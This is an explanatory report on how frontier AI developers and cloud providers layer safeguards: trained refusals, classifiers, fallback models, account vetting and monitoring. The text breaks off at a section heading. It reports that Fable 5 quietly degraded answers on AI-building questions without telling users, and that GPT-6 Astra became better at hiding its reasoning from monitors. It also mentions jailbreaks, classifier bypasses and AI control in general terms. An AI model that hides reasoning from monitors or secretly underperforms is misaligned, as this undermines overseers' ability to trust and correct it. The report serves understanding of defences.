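# Built-in safeguards in frontier language models and their distribution through cloud platforms

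## How a model reaches its customers and where safeguards sit

A frontier language model is an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code and is among the most capable of its day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and charge customers to use them. Some of the models' abilities would also help criminals, so developers ship them with built-in safeguards that refuse, block or reroute dangerous requests. A customer can buy access to the same model from its developer or from a cloud company, which rents out computers and software over the internet. The largest cloud companies are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Some safeguards are trained into the model, while others are separate programs that someone has to run alongside it. Whether a customer gets the protection the developer described at launch therefore depends partly on which company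 handles the request.

Where safeguards sit became a pressing question in the spring of 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Nine weeks later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, describing it as a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with new safeguards. Vetted users could get the same underlying model, called Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic soon suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. OpenAI's models had reached Amazon's cloud in late April, after years of exclusivity at Microsoft.

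### One request and its answer

Businesses often use a model through their own programs, which send it text and use its replies, rather than through a chat window. When Fable 5 went on sale on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, AWS published a short sample program that shows the parts of this exchange. The program gives an endpoint, the network address where the provider answers requests, and a key that identifies the customer's account. It specifies the model and caps the reply at 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt, the text the model is to work on, is an instruction to design a computer system that can handle 100,000 requests a second across several regions.

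Behind the endpoint, the provider's software checks the key and passes the prompt to the machines that hold the model. The model is mostly weights, which are numbers fixed during training that it uses to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "inference" for the step in which a finished model applies what it learned to a new input. Inference does not change the weights. The model produces its output token by token, and the provider sends the text back to the customer's program. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 at launch.

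Customers who use Claude models or OpenAI's leading models don't get the weights, which stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Every request passes through those machines, and whoever runs them can inspect it, block it or keep a copy. Some other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an "open-weight" model, run it privately and retrain it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this makes its safeguards much easier to remove.

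### Four places where a safeguard can act

It is hard to decide which requests to stop because much dangerous knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Instructions for opening a door without its key are as useful to a burglar as to a tenant who has lost the key. Similarly, a request to find the weak point in a program can read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from an attacker.

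Developers can build safeguards into the model itself, which is one of several places to put them. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline, which changes its weights. Nothing extra has to run when a customer sends a prompt, and anyone who copies the weights also copies the trained refusals. But whether the model refuses depends on how it interprets the prompt, and people can word prompts in endless ways. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as falsely claiming that someone has already approved the request.

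Developers therefore also run safety classifiers beside the model. These are smaller automated systems used only to flag or block requests or outputs in a restricted category. AWS, in an April 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, defined a classifier as an algorithm that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Because the classifier is a separate system, a prompt that gets around the main model's own safeguards does not automatically get past it. When a classifier blocked Fable 5, a fallback arranged by Anthropic could have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, with a notice to the user. If a block comes partway through a conversation, AWS charges Fable's price for the earlier tokens and the lower Opus price for the rest.

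A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Making it more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A developer that is more concerned about false negatives will accept a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately has the classifier block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Because harmful requests are rare, that margin can lead a provider to block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier judges about 99% of all requests correctly.

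Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes both justified and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the weaker model would answer some legitimate scientific and security requests (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

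Providers can also apply safeguards at the account level, using information that the text of a request leaves out, such as who is asking and what the same customer did before. The bluntest of these safeguards limits who can use a model at all. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) states that AWS opened the model only to organisations on an initial allow-list. Providers can also vary a model's restrictions by account. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, under which its model Astra refuses a broader range of requests about cyberattacks. Verified access instead gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

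Providers can also withdraw access after granting it. If automated checks on Bedrock point to a violation, AWS may email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend the account if the customer does not reply. These measures work best when the account holder is the person typing, but the account often belongs to a company whose own app serves thousands of people. The current *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes such a customer responsible for what its end users submit, but that does not let AWS identify them.

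The last place where safeguards can sit is the record of past traffic. An attacker can split a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent, and neither the model nor a classifier that reads one exchange at a time is likely to notice. Analysts who can search weeks of stored prompts and outputs have a better chance. Anthropic gives this as a reason for requiring that all traffic on Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, on its own platform and on those of other companies. On Bedrock, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

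Analysis after the fact cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it lets the provider suspend an account or repair a classifier before others use the same trick. It conflicts with zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs after answering. As AWS explains in *Data retention*, a customer with that setting who calls Fable 5 gets an error unless AWS has approved an exemption for the account.

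OpenAI describes its approach to cyber misuse as a stack of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection. The reasoning behind such stacks is that a request has to get past every layer to do harm. This reasoning holds only where somebody is running all the layers, and only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests.

### Three routes to a customer

The shortest route is direct access, in which the customer uses the developer's own app or programming interface. Anthropic's direct customers sign in with Anthropic, pay it and send their prompts to a service it operates, so Anthropic is in charge of all four kinds of safeguard.

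On another route, which Bedrock uses, the cloud company runs the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into a special account, one for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The developer cannot enter that account, so it sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and outputs. The trained refusals arrive with the weights, but any classifier has to run where the developer cannot watch it, and AWS handles the accounts and the stored traffic. This route does not in itself mean weaker protection, since AWS announced the same fallback to Opus 4.8 for Fable 5 on Bedrock. But when the developer describes a safeguard, it is partly describing work that the cloud company does.

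A cloud company can also list a model that the developer continues to run. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes one such product: AWS handles sign-in and billing, and Anthropic operates the service and processes the prompts. Its name makes it easy to confuse with Claude in Amazon Bedrock, which customers also buy through AWS but which AWS operates. Microsoft's catalogue of models, Microsoft Foundry, offers two hosting options. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between "Hosted on Azure" (Microsoft's cloud) and "Hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic operates the service in both cases. The labels refer to the infrastructure the model runs on. In Foundry, the Fable models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

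| Product | Route | Who runs the model | Who handles sign-in | Who sends the bill | Who processes prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Direct access | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Run by the cloud company | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Listed by the cloud, run by the developer | Anthropic | AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
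| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Listed by the cloud, run by the developer | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic |

### Why firms buy through clouds

Firms that buy models through a cloud provider save mostly on administration, not on the list price. AWS charges the same for Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic charges directly, and OpenAI's models cost the same on Bedrock as from OpenAI. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider, and what they spend on models there counts towards that commitment. Microsoft's customers get a similar arrangement. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic advertises a single invoice and, for eligible customers, payment out of an existing Azure commitment.

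Identity controls are a second reason to use a model through a cloud platform. A firm that already uses AWS has rules about what each employee and program may do, and logs of what they did. On Bedrock those rules and logs also cover the model, and the security department has no new supplier to examine. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* quoted an engineering manager at a large enterprise, for whom "the way not to get fired and sued" was to use only the companies that the enterprise's customer contracts list as allowed to process customer data.

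Platforms also differ in where they process customers' data. Bedrock lets a customer keep processing for OpenAI's models within one region. For Claude, Foundry offers only worldwide processing or, for some models, processing within the United States. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry had no European zone for Claude and that Anthropic, not Microsoft, processed the prompts. It quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. These remarks come from online forums, so they illustrate the concern within a firm but don't show how many firms share it. They do suggest that, for some buyers, whether they can use a model depends on who runs it.

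### The end of OpenAI's exclusivity at Microsoft

Until 2026, a firm that wanted OpenAI's models through a cloud had to go to Microsoft. The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies dropped the exclusivity clause in January 2025, as SiliconANGLE recounts in *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), but kept a restriction on OpenAI's programming interface. This restriction was the part that mattered to business customers, who use the interface to build the models into their own software. Anthropic's models were already on Bedrock, which one commenter quoted by InfoQ called "a huge competitive advantage" for Anthropic among large companies.

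On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft (2026) said OpenAI could now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.

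The next day, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) that a limited group of customers could use OpenAI's latest models. All inference ran on Bedrock, with AWS's own sign-in, encryption and logging. AWS made GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generally available about a month later. By then, according to InfoQ, more than 100,000 organisations were already using Bedrock, and each could add OpenAI's models without signing up a new supplier.

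## Developers' accounts of how their safeguards work

A firm choosing among these platforms learns about a model's safeguards mainly from what the developer has published, especially its safety framework and the model's system card. The framework is a standing policy for all of the company's models, and the system card reports that model's safety and capability tests at release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) outlines what the frameworks of the Forum's members, the leading developers, have in common. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must examine a model more closely or protect it better. The company tests new models against these thresholds. If a model has crossed one and could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards before release.

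Developers use broad capability thresholds to decide which models need heavy protection. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, called Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level, its first model to reach it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers describe the protective mechanisms themselves in system cards and in posts on their websites.

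### How Anthropic makes a classifier

Anthropic uses all four kinds of safeguard on Fable 5, but it has written most about the classifiers. At launch, it listed three areas the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model).

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company trains its biology classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what the classifier should catch and what it should let through. They develop training data from those rules, train the classifier on it, and check that the classifier still reacts to harmful material. When Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August 2026, it first rewrote the constitution, with comments from internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier was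 meant to let through questions about lab results or symptoms while still catching virology, toxicology and molecule design.

Such rules are hard to write because medicine often starts from dangerous materials. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A rule against isolating toxins would have stopped that work, but an exception for drug development would let anyone who wanted the toxin itself claim to be developing a drug. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers already know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

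Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, although it knew that most people asking them meant no harm. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Launching with the block gave people who wanted Fable 5 for programming or finance earlier access, but mainly disadvantaged biologists.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

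Anthropic has published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to catch. It released the list after restoring access to Fable 5 in July, some weeks after the model first went on sale. The list sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
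| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would not easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
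| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Some of the requests Anthropic prohibits have defensive uses. Security teams, for example, regularly practise hiding from their own detection software to find out whether it works. Anthropic prohibits assistance with this because it thinks it would help attackers far more than defenders.

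High-risk dual use covers much of the routine work of security professionals. A penetration tester has a client's permission to break into its network but uses the same steps as a criminal. A classifier that reads the text of a conversation cannot verify that permission, so Fable 5 treats both users the same way.

The line between high and low risk also depends on what other companies sell. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If other models can find a flaw, it would rather Fable 5 found it too, so that somebody fixes it. The same request could therefore change category because a competitor released a better model. The rule is a sensible measure of added danger, but it is difficult to apply. Someone who asks a model to look for flaws in a program usually doesn't know how well hidden they are, and a classifier usually can't determine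 this from the request alone. This may be part of why Anthropic blocks so much in a category it does not consider very worrying.

Anthropic treats taking malware apart as benign but debugging it as prohibited, so an analyst who repairs a broken sample to watch it run could move from benign to prohibited use in a single conversation. Its cybersecurity classifiers are not designed to catch fraud, cheating in games, automated ticket buying or cryptocurrency theft. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not regard all of them as harmful.

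### What a wider safety margin costs

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one. A wider margin catches more harmful requests and also makes jailbreaks less useful, since many are narrow and get a request only slightly past the classifier. If the classifier's boundary is set so that it also blocks many harmless requests, someone who gets slightly past it gains only routine help that was blocked as a precaution. After the suspension in June, Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier to stop one reported bypass and acknowledged that the new version would flag more ordinary programming work.

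Anthropic's diagrams of the margin have no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to show the tradeoff. Suppose, as before, that 100 requests in 1,000,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier might catch 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.5% of the others, missing 5 harmful requests and blocking about 5,000 harmless ones. A wide margin might raise those rates to 99% and 4%, so that the classifier misses 1 harmful request and blocks about 40,000 harmless ones.

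The wide margin stops four more harmful requests but mistakenly blocks about 35,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 8,750 for each harmful request stopped. That is far too many mistakes if the harmful request is for a trick that any search engine will turn up, but a developer may gladly accept them to avoid giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The right margin therefore differs from one subject to another, and customers wouldn't learn much from a single error rate for a whole model.

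The example also treats each harmful request as a single event, but a blocked attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker tends to reuse ideas and learns from failure. But repeated attempts can still get past a classifier with a low miss rate, so somebody needs to watch for accounts that keep trying.

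### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

With fallback, a customer whose harmless question triggers a classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Each of the 40,000 mistakes in the invented example therefore does less harm, so the developer can accept more of them to keep a wide margin. Anthropic presents fallback as a far better experience than an outright refusal.

Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model lacks the ability that made the stronger one dangerous. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback with the newer Opus 5, which it said could give a malicious user less help with biology than Fable 5 could. As the fallback models improve, Anthropic has to make that judgement again for each one or block some requests outright.

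Customers can see this kind of fallback happen, but for the first days after launch Fable 5 apparently had another safeguard that they could not see. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. That subject was not among the three areas in Anthropic's launch post. The website Tech Jacks Solutions, relying on press reports, wrote that nothing in the software's replies revealed this to developers. By June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic had conceded that it made the "wrong tradeoff". It then sent the affected requests openly to Opus 4.8, with a reason that a customer's program could read and record. If these secondhand accounts are right, customers who relied on the launch post's list of classifiers did not know everything that was changing the answers.

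Later versions kept the division between a protected model for everyone and a less restricted one for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was on general sale while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, says that the two are again the same underlying model and that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Access to the less restricted model changed more, as Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos.

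### OpenAI's layers around Astra

OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra around the risks that a malicious user might get the model to attack something and that the model might take a harmful action nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate monitoring systems for the two risks, which supplement the model's own training.

Astra's training includes practice in resisting jailbreaks. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also trains Astra in simulated working environments, some modelled on real traffic. Astra can run commands and use software tools, so it has to learn to act safely during long tasks.

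OpenAI trained Astra to apply a standard limit and a stricter one for higher-risk accounts. The model assists with much dual-use cybersecurity work under the standard limit but declines most of that work under the stricter one. OpenAI's monitoring also covers more of the surrounding conversation for higher-risk accounts. Two customers who send Astra the same prompt can therefore get different answers if OpenAI assesses their accounts differently. OpenAI bases these assessments on "a variety of signals", which it does not list.

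OpenAI runs a two-stage misuse monitor, separate from the model, on all conversations. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner determines which kind of threat, if any, the response falls under and blocks the response if it is high-risk.

The invented example shows why a company would split the work. Suppose the first stage uses the wide margin and sends 99 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones to the second stage, which blocks 97% of the harmful requests and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Together the two stages stop 96 harmful requests and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones. This is slightly better on both counts than the single classifier with the narrow margin, and the slow, expensive model processes only about 4% of the traffic. The first stage is the weak point,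 because requests that the fast classifier clears never reach the safety reasoner.

OpenAI compares its safety reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it has released for classifying text. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that, in testing, OpenAI gave the model written policies along with the text to be judged. A company using a model this way can change a rule by editing the written policy, whereas Anthropic's procedure for biology requires new training data and a retrained classifier. OpenAI calls its safety reasoner "similar" and "specially trained", so it may not be as easy to change.

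For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers. As a model generates an answer, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The classifier looks for patterns in them that suggest harmful content is coming. If it finds one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. One advantage of this method is that disguising a request may not hide the patterns it produces in the activations.

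OpenAI has to train and adjust activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. These classifiers also need numbers from inside the model, so whoever operates the model has to run them or give them access to those numbers, whereas a classifier that reads only text could in principle run anywhere between the customer and the model.

### Stopping actions that nobody authorised

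OpenAI's other monitoring system looks for signs that Astra is doing something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or moving sensitive data. It reads the conversation and Astra's actions and chain of thought (the working notes the model writes before and during a task). If it finds a possible serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that some harmful actions can happen before the system intervenes, because it runs alongside the model. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its working notes reveal, which weakens any monitor that depends on them.

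The level of this protection depends on the product. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users may be able to review a paused task and let it continue. A task stopped through the API cannot resume. If a business uses OpenAI's newer Responses API without keeping a record that links its requests, the system can still raise an alert, but it can't combine the requests into one task or pause them automatically. OpenAI does not run the monitor on Astra in its older Chat Completions API, explaining that this API doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time.

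OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published on the same day as the system card, omits all of these exceptions. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had added the monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment of Astra. A buyer who read only the summary would expect the same protection everywhere. The exceptions show that a safeguard can vary among one developer's own products, even when no cloud company is involved.

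A business whose app serves many people can attach an optional safety identifier to each request it sends OpenAI, showing which end user the request came from. If the business includes the identifier, OpenAI can act against one user instead of cutting off the whole business.

### Google's account, and a comparison

Google released Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously than Anthropic released Fable 5. It initially gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News, October 1, 2026). Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google published its own safety report later in October.

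Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides the protections into model training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, "AI control", and trusted access for vetted users. AI control covers methods meant to contain a model even if it tries to do something its developer does not want. Google assesses its safeguards against cybersecurity misuse and against chemical and biological misuse by how much harmful material they cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks.

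Future AGI, an outside company that sells its own AI products, says Argon's safeguards include adversarial training and real-time checks for cyber and biological misuse that take the course of a conversation into account. It warns that outside those subjects, someone can still manipulate the model through small steps that each look harmless. As a vendor's analysis, this is weaker evidence than a document from Google would be.

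Google researchers have also studied methods similar to OpenAI's activation classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is about using probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful user requests. The paper came out in January, months before Gemini 4, so it does not establish whether Argon uses probes.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* distinguishes filters that customers cannot configure from content filters, whose thresholds customers can set for common types of harm. Loosening a content filter therefore does not turn off the protections that Google controls. The two are easy to confuse because documents about both use the word "safety".

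| Layer | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained refusals | Trained refusals, with a stricter limit that OpenAI can switch on | Model training, including adversarial training according to Future AGI |
| Checks during use | Classifiers trained from written rules | Two-stage misuse monitor on all conversations, plus activation classifiers for higher-risk uses | Safeguards at inference time; according to Future AGI, these follow the course of a conversation on cyber and biology |
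| Accounts and past traffic | Access controls and offline monitoring | Stricter limit, restriction, suspension or ban | Monitoring after launch and account enforcement |
| The model's own unauthorised actions | Alignment tests before release; the posts on Fable 5's safeguards describe no live monitor | Live monitor that can pause or end a task, with gaps by product | "AI control", including monitoring and prevention |
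| Exceptions for vetted users | Claude Mythos | Daybreak Blue and a biology programme | Fairwind Program |

The three designs are broadly similar and differ most in how they handle borderline requests. Anthropic blocks broadly but has a weaker model answer the blocked requests. OpenAI puts more effort into deciding which requests and accounts to block, then withholds the answer. A business switching from one model to the other can expect a different kind of failure, since Fable 5 sometimes gives a lower-quality answer and Astra sometimes gives an interrupted one.

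### What the law makes developers publish

Developers used to publish these accounts only because they had promised to. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model so far, without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused the company of breaking commitments it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

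California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this practice a legal requirement. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model above the computing threshold, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Customers can't easily tell whether the law covers a particular model, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train it.

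SB 53 allows a company to remove passages from the documents it publishes if they would expose trade secrets or endanger security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Readers therefore have some reason to trust plain factual claims in these documents, but less reason to trust a phrase like "strong safeguards", which would be hard to prove false.

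The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories send a safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Signatories may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets.

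Neither set of rules requires a developer to tell the public how sensitive a classifier is, what examples it was trained on or how often it errs. Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this, since an attacker who knew exactly what a classifier blocks could write requests that fall just short of it. OpenAI describes its account of Astra's safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, and says the full version contains details that might help attackers. OpenAI's leadership relied on the internal report when it decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

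Secrecy about training data extends beyond safeguards to the models themselves. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on openness, listed the sources of usage data used to train Google's flagship model as "not disclosed". For a safety classifier, the undisclosed training data would show which harmless requests it was trained on, and therefore which professions it was likely to obstruct.

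The figures developers publish are not enough to work out how many harmless requests a classifier blocks. That calculation requires the classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic and the share of that traffic that is harmful. Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions provides neither. OpenAI's card reports a score of 0.978 for Astra on not refusing harmless biology requests, but this measures the model's trained refusals without the monitors around it. The test prompts came from synthetic data, deliberate attacks and real use, so they are not a sample of what customers normally ask.

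The companies that published these documents also sell the models. This matters most when they judge their own work, as when Anthropic calls Fable 5's safeguards the strongest it has ever applied to a model. Admissions that could lose them customers are more credible, such as Anthropic's statement that it blocks many harmless requests and OpenAI's list of interfaces where its monitoring is weaker or absent.

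Accurate accounts of safeguards go out of date as developers change them. Anthropic says its four categories describe the "current intended behavior" of its classifiers, which may change as it learns from their use. It retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within a month of launch and its biology classifier within two months. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra system card, with entries up to September 29. None of the entries concerns the safeguards against misuse, although OpenAI warns in the card that the thresholds for acting against accounts will continue to change.

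## Programmes that give verified users fewer restrictions

Classifiers cannot tell a penetration tester from a criminal by text alone, so developers sell the same model under several levels of restriction and use the customer's identity to decide which level applies. By May 2025, Anthropic had exempted some users from its classifiers' limits on output. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

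Suppose customers send 10,000 requests for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and 500 of them come from attackers. If they are all worded the same, a classifier can only block all 10,000 or none. Suppose also that customers who pass a vetting procedure send 6,000 of the legitimate requests and 5 of the harmful ones. If the developer answers only those customers, it serves 6,000 legitimate requests and blocks 495 of the 500 harmful ones. It also blocks 3,500 legitimate requests from people who did not apply or did not pass, and much of the dispute over these programmes is about those people.

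Vetting establishes who holds an account, but not who is using it or what that person intends. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their profession did not guarantee harmless work, whatever kind of access they had. Besides checking applicants, developers therefore set strict sign-in rules and keep monitoring the people they admit.

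### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview, was the most selective of these programmes. Anthropic wanted the organisations that secure the most critical software to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became widely available or reached attackers. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in early June, and that Mythos Preview had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That figure does not measure how many flaws the software's owners had fixed.

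A week later, Anthropic let these partners upgrade to Mythos 5, which came without the cybersecurity safeguards and cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. It planned a different version for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A Mythos customer can therefore still run into restrictions outside the field Anthropic vetted it for.

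After the suspension in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar limit on access to Mythos 5.1 in September, when the company was still working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. In November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available through the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program.

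### Anthropic's three tiers for cybersecurity

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally offered one level of reduced safeguards, only on Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic split the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
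|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | None by default; individual access covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

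An individual applicant shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and attests that it has certain controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks and devices that the organisation manages. Anthropic partly relies on the applicant's word, but it enforces some rules in software. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

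Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. It is moving Glasswing's members into this tier without making them qualify again for current models.

Even at the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval before it uses the model for clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

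### Access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professional biologists avoid the fallback on the public Fable models. It offers them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for research and development, while safeguards in other fields stay in place. By September Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, though it did not say how many, and it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

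OpenAI runs a smaller-scale equivalent for "select institutions", which must already have service agreements with it. It considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Institutions it admits get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. Biologists who work without an institution cannot join.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

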